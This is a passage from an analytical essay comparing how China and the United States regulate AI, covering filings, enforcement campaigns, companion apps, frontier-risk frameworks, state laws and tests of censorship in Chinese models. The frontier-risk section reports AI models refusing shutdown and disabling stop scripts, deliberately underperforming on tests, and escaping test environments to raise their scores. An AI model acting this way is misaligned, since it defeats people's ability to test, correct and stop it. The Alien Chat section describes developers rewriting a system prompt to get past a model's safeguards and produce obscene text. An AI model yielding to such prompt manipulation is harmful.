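Reviews seem to have become faster since the long waits Sheehan describes, at least in Beijing. In February 2026, city officials told a press conference that the average filing time had fallen from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They credited a "one-on-one" guidance scheme, which they said had helped 54 models through filing and 43 products through registration.

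The officials who reported this average were also taking credit for it, and it covers only Beijing. The city had 216 filed models by then, more than any other place in China, so its regulators have had the most practice and other cities may be slower. The average presumably counts from when a company submits its documents, which would leave out the time spent sampling data and writing thousands of test questions. That preparation could easily take longer than the review. The average probably also leaves out companies that gave up several months into the review.

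Still, if the fall from four months to two is even roughly right, it is large, and the burden is now much lighter than the one Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote about in 2023. But two months is twice the thirty days of testing in the American order of June 2026, and Chinese companies can't decline the review. They can keep training their next model while they wait, though, so a delayed launch need not delay their research by the same amount.

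### Local regulators

The CAC completes the filing at national level, but companies apply through their local internet regulator. Local offices handle app registration themselves and do much of the everyday inspection and enforcement. A company in Hangzhou would therefore deal mostly with officials in Zhejiang province, and its experience could differ from that of a competitor in Beijing.

The number of registrations differs from place to place. Beijing had registered 147 apps by January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Guangdong, which has several times as many people and a large technology industry, had registered 47 by 20 April, according to a Yicai headline. This doesn't show that Guangdong's regulators are stricter, because the difference might only reflect where start-ups gather or what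 each office counts as a separate product.

Local governments have a reason to help companies complete the filing process. Beijing's officials announced the shorter waits at a press conference about making the city a global model for the digital economy, and the city presents its number of filed models as an achievement on its website. Regulators in a city that competes for AI companies will probably not want a reputation for delaying applications. But the CAC also gives local offices targets for cleaning up AI products, and a local official presumably doesn't want to have approved a chatbot that causes a national scandal.

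Local offices also vary in their methods. According to the CAC, in the first half of 2026 Beijing's office combined companies' own checks with routine inspections and technical screening, while Jiangsu's opened a special channel for complaints about AI. Guangdong's office supervised companies on site and summoned them for formal talks. Officials in Zhejiang had companies improve how their systems judge the meaning of a text and frequently rerun old tests to catch new faults.

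It is difficult to generalize about how strictly China enforces its national rules, because the officials who ask for another round of tests are usually local.

### Campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC does much of its public enforcement through campaigns lasting several months, in which it gives local offices and internet platforms a set of targets. It ran a campaign against the misuse of AI in 2025 and began another in April 2026. The first phase of the 2026 campaign targeted missing filings and registrations, weak safety filters, missing labels and data poisoning (planting material in training data to change how a model behaves).

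The CAC reported that by early July regulators had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and had removed over 6 million pieces of content. They had also taken down more than 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets.

The figure of 14,000 products far exceeds the number of services and apps that had completed a filing or registration by the end of June, which was under 1,600 nationwide. Many of the 14,000 were probably very small. The CAC's count includes websites, apps and "agents", some of which are little more than characters that users create on a larger platform. The CAC didn't say how many of the products lacked a filing, but such products were one of its main targets, so a fair number of developers had probably launched without one. Regulators do act against companies that skip the procedure, but many companies seem to have operated without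 a filing for a while before regulators acted.

App stores, which have to check for filings anyway, also became stricter. During the campaign, Huawei's app store added a special review of AI filings and labels.

The second phase mostly targeted how people used AI. The CAC reported in September that it had led to the removal of more than 5.6 million pieces of content, and to action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. It published seven groups of sample cases. Six concerned social media accounts, including ones that posted fake disasters, celebrities with swapped faces, or vulgar AI versions of classics such as *Journey to the West*. The seventh concerned AI products, where regulators had found pornographic material in agents' pictures, descriptions and conversations. Operators that refused to fix such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

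None of the seven groups concerned a chatbot that gave forbidden political answers, although preventing such answers was the main purpose of the Interim Measures. Tests before release and filters afterwards may catch nearly all of these answers, and the CAC may prefer not to publicize the rest. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how strictly officials police political speech by chatbots.

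They contain even less about frontier risk. The closest example in the first phase was the CAC's statement that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, had blocked people from using its AI to write viruses and phishing software. MiniMax imposed that restriction on its users, and the CAC reported no action against any developer for making a model that was too capable.

### Penalties for missing labels

The CAC announced its first large enforcement action under the labelling rules in February 2026 (Li, 2026, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*). Platforms penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 pieces of content (TechNode, 2026). By early May, more than 98,000 accounts had been removed over unlabelled AI content, according to the OECD's AI incident database (*China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026). These penalties fell on the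 people who posted the content.

In April the CAC also summoned the operators of three products from ByteDance, one of China's largest AI developers, for not labelling AI content properly, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. The products were the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox, an app for creating virtual characters. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) mentions inquiries, warnings, orders to correct the problem, and penalties for the individuals responsible.

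A warning is close to the mildest step the CAC can take. The CAC could have suspended the products if ByteDance had refused to cooperate. But it also named the company publicly and punished people who worked on the products, which may matter more to managers than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

### Companion apps

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew AI companion apps when the rules on emotional companions took effect in July 2026, according to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026). One user lost a virtual boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. ByteDance directed people to a separate app for AI characters and stories, which she said was "just not the same".

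The rules don't forbid companions for adults. These companies could have kept their apps by meeting the requirements on dependence, crises and children, but they evidently decided that it wasn't worth it. Some companion services may survive in a more cautious form, since the CAC's notice for September and October includes one filing for a service of this kind. Still, a count of fines and closures understates how strict the companion rules are, because it leaves out the products that three of China's largest technology companies gave up while people were using them.

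This doesn't apply to all of Chinese AI. A company that stops offering virtual boyfriends can move its engineers to a coding assistant, which the companion rules don't cover.

### The Alien Chat case

The harshest punishments have come under ordinary criminal law. On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai appeal court upheld prison sentences for two people behind Alien Chat, a companion app for young adults. One was sentenced to four years and the other to eighteen months. Beijing News describes it as the first case in China of an AI service provider going to prison over obscene content.

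The developers launched the app in June 2023, using a foreign language model. According to the trial judgment, as reported by the Yangtse Evening Post, they wrote and revised its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) to overcome the model's moral limits, so that it could keep producing obscene text. The app gained 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan, or roughly $500,000. Police experts sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and judged 3,618 obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one obscene chat.

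Police arrested the two in April 2024 after complaints from users, and the app shut down. A district court convicted them in September 2025 of producing obscene material for profit. They appealed, and the higher court adjourned its first hearing in January 2026 to consider whether it needed experts to explain the technology. It later upheld the sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material.

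That change was one of several. According to Beijing News, police opened the case as illegal use of an information network, then detained one of the defendants for producing obscene material. Prosecutors later charged that defendant with disseminating it. The trial court decided the offence was production, and the appeal court decided it was both. Chinese officials took more than two years to agree on the underlying question of whether the developer, the user or the model had produced the words.

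The case shows that a Chinese developer can go to prison for what a chatbot writes in private conversations. But the courts found that these developers had deliberately made a model produce pornography and charged for access to it. If courts keep to the same reasoning, a company whose assistant occasionally writes something obscene despite its filters would be in a much better position. The case is also weak evidence that China's AI rules are strict, because the obscenity offence doesn't depend on any AI regulation.

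Prosecutors have brought at least one similar case. Sina's *将AI虚拟恋人异化为批量制黄工具，6人被判刑* (2026) reports that six people were sentenced over a virtual lover app that generated tens of thousands of obscene images. The case involved just over 170,000 yuan (about $25,000), so small operators can't assume prosecutors will ignore them.

### Whether enforcement is lenient

Much of this record fits the view that Chinese AI regulation is strict on paper and lenient in practice. More services complete the filing every year, and waits have shortened in the city with the most filings. When ByteDance broke the labelling rules, the CAC reportedly responded mainly with warnings and orders. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the hardest data requirements, and Sheehan judges that enforcement became more reasonable over time. A government that wants its AI companies to catch up with America's has an obvious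 motive to write strict rules and apply them gently.

If this view is right, it weakens the reply's second step, that the rules burden Chinese developers. Someone who compares the texts of Chinese and American law would overestimate that burden. The view most weakens the 2023 version of the reply, which depends on the rules being a real handicap. Sheehan's version could still hold, but it would show only that gently enforced rules are compatible with rapid progress.

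Defenders of the reply can answer that penalties are a bad measure of the regulatory burden because most of the burden comes from regular contact with officials. The CAC reported that in the second phase of the 2026 campaign, Zhejiang's officials met individually with major platforms to review their compliance and pressed them to improve their internal controls. Guangdong's officials followed up with the operators of several apps one by one. A company can hardly ignore such advice when it comes from the office that will handle its next filing, so it does extra work that doesn't show up in the regulations or the penalty counts. On this account, large companies could be receiving few serious penalties because they do what officials ask before officials resort to penalizing them.

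I find it hard to see how the published record could settle this.

 

Contact with officials can also save a company work, and Beijing's guidance scheme seems to have halved the wait. The CAC's notices do not include the number of hours that companies' staff spend on meetings and repeat tests, which is needed to judge whether companies gain or lose overall.

Leniency also depends on the subject, and officials can withdraw it. Stanciuc reports that Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told reporters the government had "a strong incentive to tighten regulations" on companion apps because it had seen the psychological harm linked to chatbots in the United States. A developer whose filing went smoothly can't be sure that next year's campaign won't affect its product. That uncertainty is also a burden, though probably a heavier one for a start-up with one product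 than for Alibaba.

So far, regulators and courts have been toughest on pornography, virtual partners and misleading posts. The race objection is mainly about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and the published record shows little sign that these companies are treated harshly once their models are on the market. Their burden is mostly the work and waiting before release.

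## Chinese and American rules compared by type of risk

Whether China or the United States regulates AI more strictly depends on the type of harm. In China, most of the work before launching a chatbot concerns what it may say to the public. American law requires no similar work, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. But American companies must obey state AI laws and older laws on privacy, copyright and consumer protection, and people who think an AI product has harmed them can sue.

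| Risk | China | United States | Stricter on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Binding tests, filters and responsibility for answers | No equivalent | China, by a long way |
| Deepfakes and labels | Binding national duty to label most synthetic content | Binding but narrower federal and state laws | China |
| Children and AI companions | Binding national rules since July 2026 | Binding laws in some states, and lawsuits | China on paper, closer in practice |
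| Personal data | Binding national statute | Binding state laws; limited federal law | China, though not on the state itself |
| Copyright | Binding duty, small known awards | Ordinary copyright law, very large claims | Probably the United States |
| Frontier risk | Guidance and company promises | Binding law in California, and in New York from January 2027 | The United States, narrowly |

### Political speech, deepfakes and labels

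The First Amendment would almost certainly stop an American government from requiring chatbots to give government-approved answers about politics. The closest rule is a July 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A company that ignores it may lose government customers but can sell the same model to everyone else.

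China's strict rules on political speech are a poor guide to what American AI rules would cost, because nobody in Congress is proposing comparable political tests for chatbots.

The two countries' rules are more alike on deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. California's AI Transparency Act, scheduled to apply from August 2026, requires large providers to put a hidden label in synthetic images, video and audio and to offer users a visible one. China's rules also require the hidden label, but they make the visible label the default, cover text as well, and apply nationwide.

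China's deepfake rules also protect people whose faces or voices others might use. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, a 2023 paper on the first two Chinese AI regulations, notes that providers of face- or voice-editing tools must prompt users to notify the person concerned and get that person's consent. A dishonest user could presumably ignore the prompt, since the provider has to do nothing more. Still, no federal American law gives people this protection for every kind of edited image.

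American courts can also overturn such rules. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms and the other because it violated the right to free speech. A Chinese company has no comparable way to get the labelling measures overturned.

### Children and AI companions

China's ban on virtual partners for minors goes further than the main American state laws. The final rules protect children more strongly than the draft did but are milder in other respects, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

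California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. They must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. New York has had a similar but shorter law since November 2025. Neither state forbids sixteen-year-olds from using chatbots as romantic partners.

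Companies can owe more for violations in the United States than in China. The largest fine in China's companion rules is 200,000 yuan, or less than $30,000. SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and families can also bring ordinary wrongful-death claims for far larger sums. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, describes a growing number of such claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. The families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides.

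Lawsuits can change products as well. In November 2025, Character.AI, an American AI companion company that several families had sued, stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, although no statute required it to. For the company's teenage users, the change was at least as strict as the Chinese rule that came into force eight months later, but it applied to only one company and came only after the deaths that led to the lawsuits.

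### Personal data and copyright

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, requires companies to have consent or another legal basis to use personal information. The maximum fine is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking this law and two others on data and network security. That is far more than any fine the AI regulations themselves allow.

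The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own, and a federal law requires parental consent before online services collect data from children under thirteen. But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, has sometimes ordered companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A similar order could force a developer to delete a large language model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

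China's privacy law is broader than American law, so a company serving the whole country has more requirements to meet in China. But it offers much less protection against the government, which requires providers to verify users' identities and uses facial recognition to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang, as the Asia Society paper describes. Someone who cares about privacy in general would probably not call China the stricter country.

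Copyright may be the one ordinary commercial matter that poses a greater legal risk to American developers than to Chinese ones. Chinese providers are legally required to respect intellectual property, and courts sometimes enforce this. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found an AI company liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,500.

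In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but that it had no right to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, roughly a thousand times the maximum fine under China's amended Cybersecurity Law. The plaintiffs had sued under the Copyright Act of 1976, which doesn't mention AI.

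### China's guidance on frontier risk

Of the risks compared, frontier risk matters most for the race objection. China's main document on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) first published in 2024. The committee released the third version on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the CAC, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

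TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is direct about the dangers of autonomous AI, describing models that refused to shut down and disabled the scripts meant to stop them. It also describes models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, and others that broke out of a test environment and entered real computer systems to improve their scores. Safety researchers in California worry about much the same cases. In its preface, the framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of its progress may exceed what people can foresee or control.

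The framework bases its advice on three groups of risk: faults in the technology itself, such as a model that deceives its testers; how people use it, including for cyberattacks; and wider effects on society, up to AI escaping human control. Developers are supposed to grade a risk by where the system is used, how intelligent it is and how many people use it, and then choose safeguards to match. An appendix covers agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves. The framework also points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that its developer can't fix every copy afterwards.

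The first version already advised developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training sets. The third version still covers such weapons, and Carr reports that it proposes continual safety evaluations, human control and mechanisms for emergency intervention. A Chinese developer that followed all of this would be doing much of what American safety researchers ask for.

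But the framework is guidance, and a company would break no law by ignoring it. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said the framework is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark", which regulators may follow when they oversee companies.

This distinction is less sharp in China than in America, as the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 shows. If the CAC began asking for evidence of weapons tests before completing a filing, the framework could also become binding in practice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version, argues that the CAC uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

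There is little sign that this has happened yet. When the third version came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). His call suggests that not every developer already had to pass such tests.

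The text also calls the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority". Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips, so the document is clearly not meant to slow Chinese AI down.

Beijing's interest in frontier risk seems to be growing. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about open-source misuse and loss of control in the second version. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, and a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. A 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause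 mass casualties soon. That inference may be too strong, since an "AI security incident" could also be a large data leak.

Other official bodies are less worried. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Perhaps the fairest summary comes from a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, who said that Chinese leaders had raised the subject but "haven't made up their mind" about it.

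China may adopt a binding limit based on what an AI model can do, which its current AI regulations lack. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with a ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code and restrictions on tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The list was not yet final. But the controls would apply only to exports, so a Chinese company could still build the same tools and use them in China. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the controls did not mean the end of open-weight models.

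### Promises by Chinese companies

Companies can also commit to safety measures that the law doesn't require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks setting out the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier company to sign, although the organisers had approached others.

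That December, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, a domestic set of promises that Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the international ones. The text is fairly loose on frontier risk. Companies promise in the sixth commitment to assess risks in areas such as agents and robots, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", and to share their findings, which a company could do by publishing a paper on bias in robots.

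According to the Future of Life Institute, none of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published a safety framework by the summer of 2026. Z.ai had promised one in Seoul two years earlier. The institute's reviewers also criticised Chinese companies for leaving the largest dangers to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". This is a serious problem if the government itself says companies should follow voluntary guidance.

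The institute's grades fit the rest of the comparison fairly well, with Chinese companies doing relatively well on the problems that Chinese law covers and badly on those it leaves to guidance. For risk assessment, which mostly covers testing for dangerous abilities, all three Chinese companies got an F, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. For current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, well above Meta's D- and just below OpenAI's C. The grades are only rough support, though, because they are the opinions of seven reviewers and the category for current harms also includes military use.

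In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it described as nearly as good at cybersecurity as the best public American models, but at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Anyone could download the weights by late October, after a delay of about two months that no rule seems to have required.

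American companies have made fuller promises, but the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some said their decision would depend on what competitors did, which is the race objection applied to companies.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

American companies can now break the law by ignoring their own frameworks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes most start-ups and university laboratories, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By common estimates, DeepSeek's V3 used around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

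SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

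A large developer has four main duties:

- It must publish a framework explaining how it tests for these risks, what thresholds it uses, how it protects the model's weights from theft and who makes the decisions. It must then follow that framework.
- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part.
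- It must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.
- It must report critical safety incidents to that office within fifteen days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

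The duty about internal use has no counterpart in the Chinese regulations.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it targets developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million, but it will give them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

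Neither law requires a company to get permission for anything. Suppose a company in San Francisco and another in Hangzhou each train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and each finds in private tests that its model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. If its revenue is high enough, the San Francisco company must handle the finding as its published framework requires, tell California about the risk from internal use, and summarise its assessment when it releases the model. It can release the model if its framework lets the chief executive approve a release with safeguards that seem adequate.

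The Hangzhou company doesn't have to tell anyone while it uses the model only internally. If it opens a chatbot to the public, it needs a filing, which the CAC could refuse. But the questions it must prepare don't have to cover biological weapons, so the CAC might never learn what the private tests found. China has more power than California to stop a launch, but it is less likely to learn about the danger.

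SB 53 adds little more than paperwork and the risk of embarrassment for a company that already takes safety seriously. The Future of Life Institute says that American companies' frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to stop a release. A law that makes companies follow weak frameworks will be weak too. SB 53 is still stricter on frontier risk than anything binding in China, because China's binding rules barely cover it.

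The federal government adds only voluntary testing under the June 2026 order. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete", and finds that no single institution in Washington is clearly in charge of model evaluation or release decisions. It describes a similar problem in China, where the CAC shares responsibility with several ministries, the security services and the army.

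Yet the United States took the harshest known action by either government against a frontier model. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 led to the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The department used its powers over exports, so a list of AI laws would omit these orders. While they lasted, they were a much heavier burden than anything in SB 53.

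### Lawsuits and courts

Counting only AI statutes leaves out export controls. It also leaves out American product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, which apply to AI companies without naming them. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for children and it isn't, a state attorney general can sue under a general consumer protection law. The company may then have to hand over internal emails and explain its decisions to a jury.

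Chinese law also lets people sue, as the Ultraman case shows. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then the country's chief justice, publicly told judges to resist "judicial independence" as a false Western idea. A family suing a company that Beijing regards as a national champion can't count on an independent judge.

Chinese regulation is also stricter because China lacks independent courts. An American company that thinks a regulator has exceeded its powers can ask a judge to stop it, and often wins. A Chinese company can in theory challenge the CAC in court, but the judges and the regulator both answer to the party. The Asia Society paper argues that vague duties such as not disrupting "economic and social order" give officials nearly unlimited discretion and allow selective enforcement, which it calls "rule by, not of, law".

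These differences don't cancel out, because the two systems burden developers at different times. A Chinese developer has to satisfy officials before launch, while an American one can launch first and may face an enormous bill years later. Since the race objection is mainly about delay, American lawsuits are a weaker answer to the reply than their size suggests. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion and kept releasing models. However, a company that expects to be sued may test its product for longer, and nobody publishes how much time this adds.

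### Whether the Chinese rules are only about censorship

Sheehan writes that China's AI rules at first protected the party's control of information and did little else, but that over the two years to June 2026 the government widened its focus to include labels, psychological harm to users and job losses caused by AI. This counts against the common objection that it is misleading to call the rules strict AI regulation because they only protect the party's control of information.

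The binding rules support him on labels and psychological harm. Requiring labels on harmless synthetic videos and banning virtual romantic partners for minors have little to do with protecting the Communist Party. Labels can also serve censorship, since hidden ones could help officials trace a forbidden video. But people in democracies want labels for their own reasons, and California requires something similar.

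His evidence on jobs is weaker. He doesn't name a regulation that protects people from losing their jobs to AI, and none of the five main regulations does so. The 2022 rules protect delivery workers from harsh scheduling algorithms, which is a different problem. According to Wen, the safety framework has treated employment as a risk since its second version, but the framework is guidance rather than regulation.

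Sheehan's account may also make the change look more recent than it was, since the first two regulations already protected consumers, workers and people's likenesses. The Asia Society paper made this case in 2023, arguing that many of the provisions were "not inherently authoritarian" and that democracies could test and adapt them. It also said that the same rules served Xi Jinping's wish to control public morals. The same regulation often serves both purposes, and a company has to comply with all of it.

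China's AI rules therefore cover more than censorship, though censorship is the main purpose of the most important one. China is stricter than the United States on several harms that American parents and consumers care about. An American legislator who wants to require labels on deepfakes or keep children off companion apps can fairly say that Chinese companies already face tougher rules.

A legislator who wants to restrain the most powerful models can't argue that China already does so. Chinese rules have widened from political speech towards consumer protection, but on frontier risk they have so far produced only a thoughtful document that no company has to follow. California already requires more of its developers on frontier risk than China does, so a stricter American law would widen the existing gap. Such a law may or may not lose the United States its lead, but the argument that China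 regulates AI more strictly gives no reason to think that Chinese developers face the same restrictions.

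## What tests of Chinese models show

If China's rules bind its developers, Chinese models should behave differently from American ones, especially on the political subjects the CAC cares most about. Researchers have tested this by asking models from both countries the same questions. Most of the Chinese models they tested censor politics, though some barely do, and the censorship doesn't seem to make them much less capable. Chinese models have also generally helped with dangerous requests more often than American ones.

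### Political censorship

The main peer-reviewed study is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They usually asked each question 100 times.

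The researchers counted short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals, a method that agreed with human and AI judgments more than 90 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent.

The results for false answers were less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was only about 8 percent, within the American range. Some false answers could also be ordinary mistakes about obscure people, though that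 seems less likely for the Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Every model Pan and Xu could compare refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 questions that Pan and Xu considered less sensitive. Both results suggest that the refusals don't simply come from Chinese-language training data or from weaker technology.

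Seven of the nine models date from 2023, which makes them old by AI standards. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for help with lawful and peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government from one request to the next.

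| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city, but wouldn't do the same for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They even refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This fits the rules quite well, since a service's "social mobilization capabilities" are one of the triggers for the filing requirement.

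American models also refused more often when the activity was in China, although no Chinese regulator approves them. They may treat political organising there as dangerous for the user. Some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same cause, so Chinese law probably does not explain all of the difference between 24 and 86 percent.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially unlikely to help with political abuses, such as rigging an election, compared with other harmful requests. The difference from American models was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Chinese models seem to be more sensitive to the topic of China than to politics in general.

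Counting refusals can miss a lot of censorship. When Liu and colleagues tested Chinese models in Chinese, 23 percent of the answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on 16 hostile questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of them. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, which would look like less censorship if only refusals were counted, but an AI judge gave their answers the highest possible score for repeating the Communist Party's version of events. Sixteen questions is a small sample, and Frank found that AI judges detect political evasion two to three times as often as people do.

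Chinese companies' models also differ widely in how much they censor. Frank screened 46 models with 32 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, each paired with a similar question about the West, such as Tiananmen Square with the Kent State shootings. Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese subjects 74 percentage points more often than the Western ones. The difference was only 9 points for Kimi K2 and zero for MiniMax. Most Western models treated both subjects alike, but Amazon's Nova had a difference of 38 points. An earlier version of the test, with only eight questions, gave Kimi K2 a difference of 88 points, which is a good reason to distrust small tests of this kind.

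Test results also differ by language. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, measured what share of Communist Party talking points a model's answers agreed with. In its December 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, the figure was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A company mainly worried about Chinese regulators would have reason to focus on its model's answers in Chinese.

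Researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai tested 20 models against China's own content requirements, using 2,303 questions in Chinese (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*). Claude 4.5 complied 98.3 percent of the time, Qwen3 98.0 percent, GPT-5.1 95.7 percent and a small DeepSeek model 86.4 percent. Five of the eleven foreign models met the threshold.

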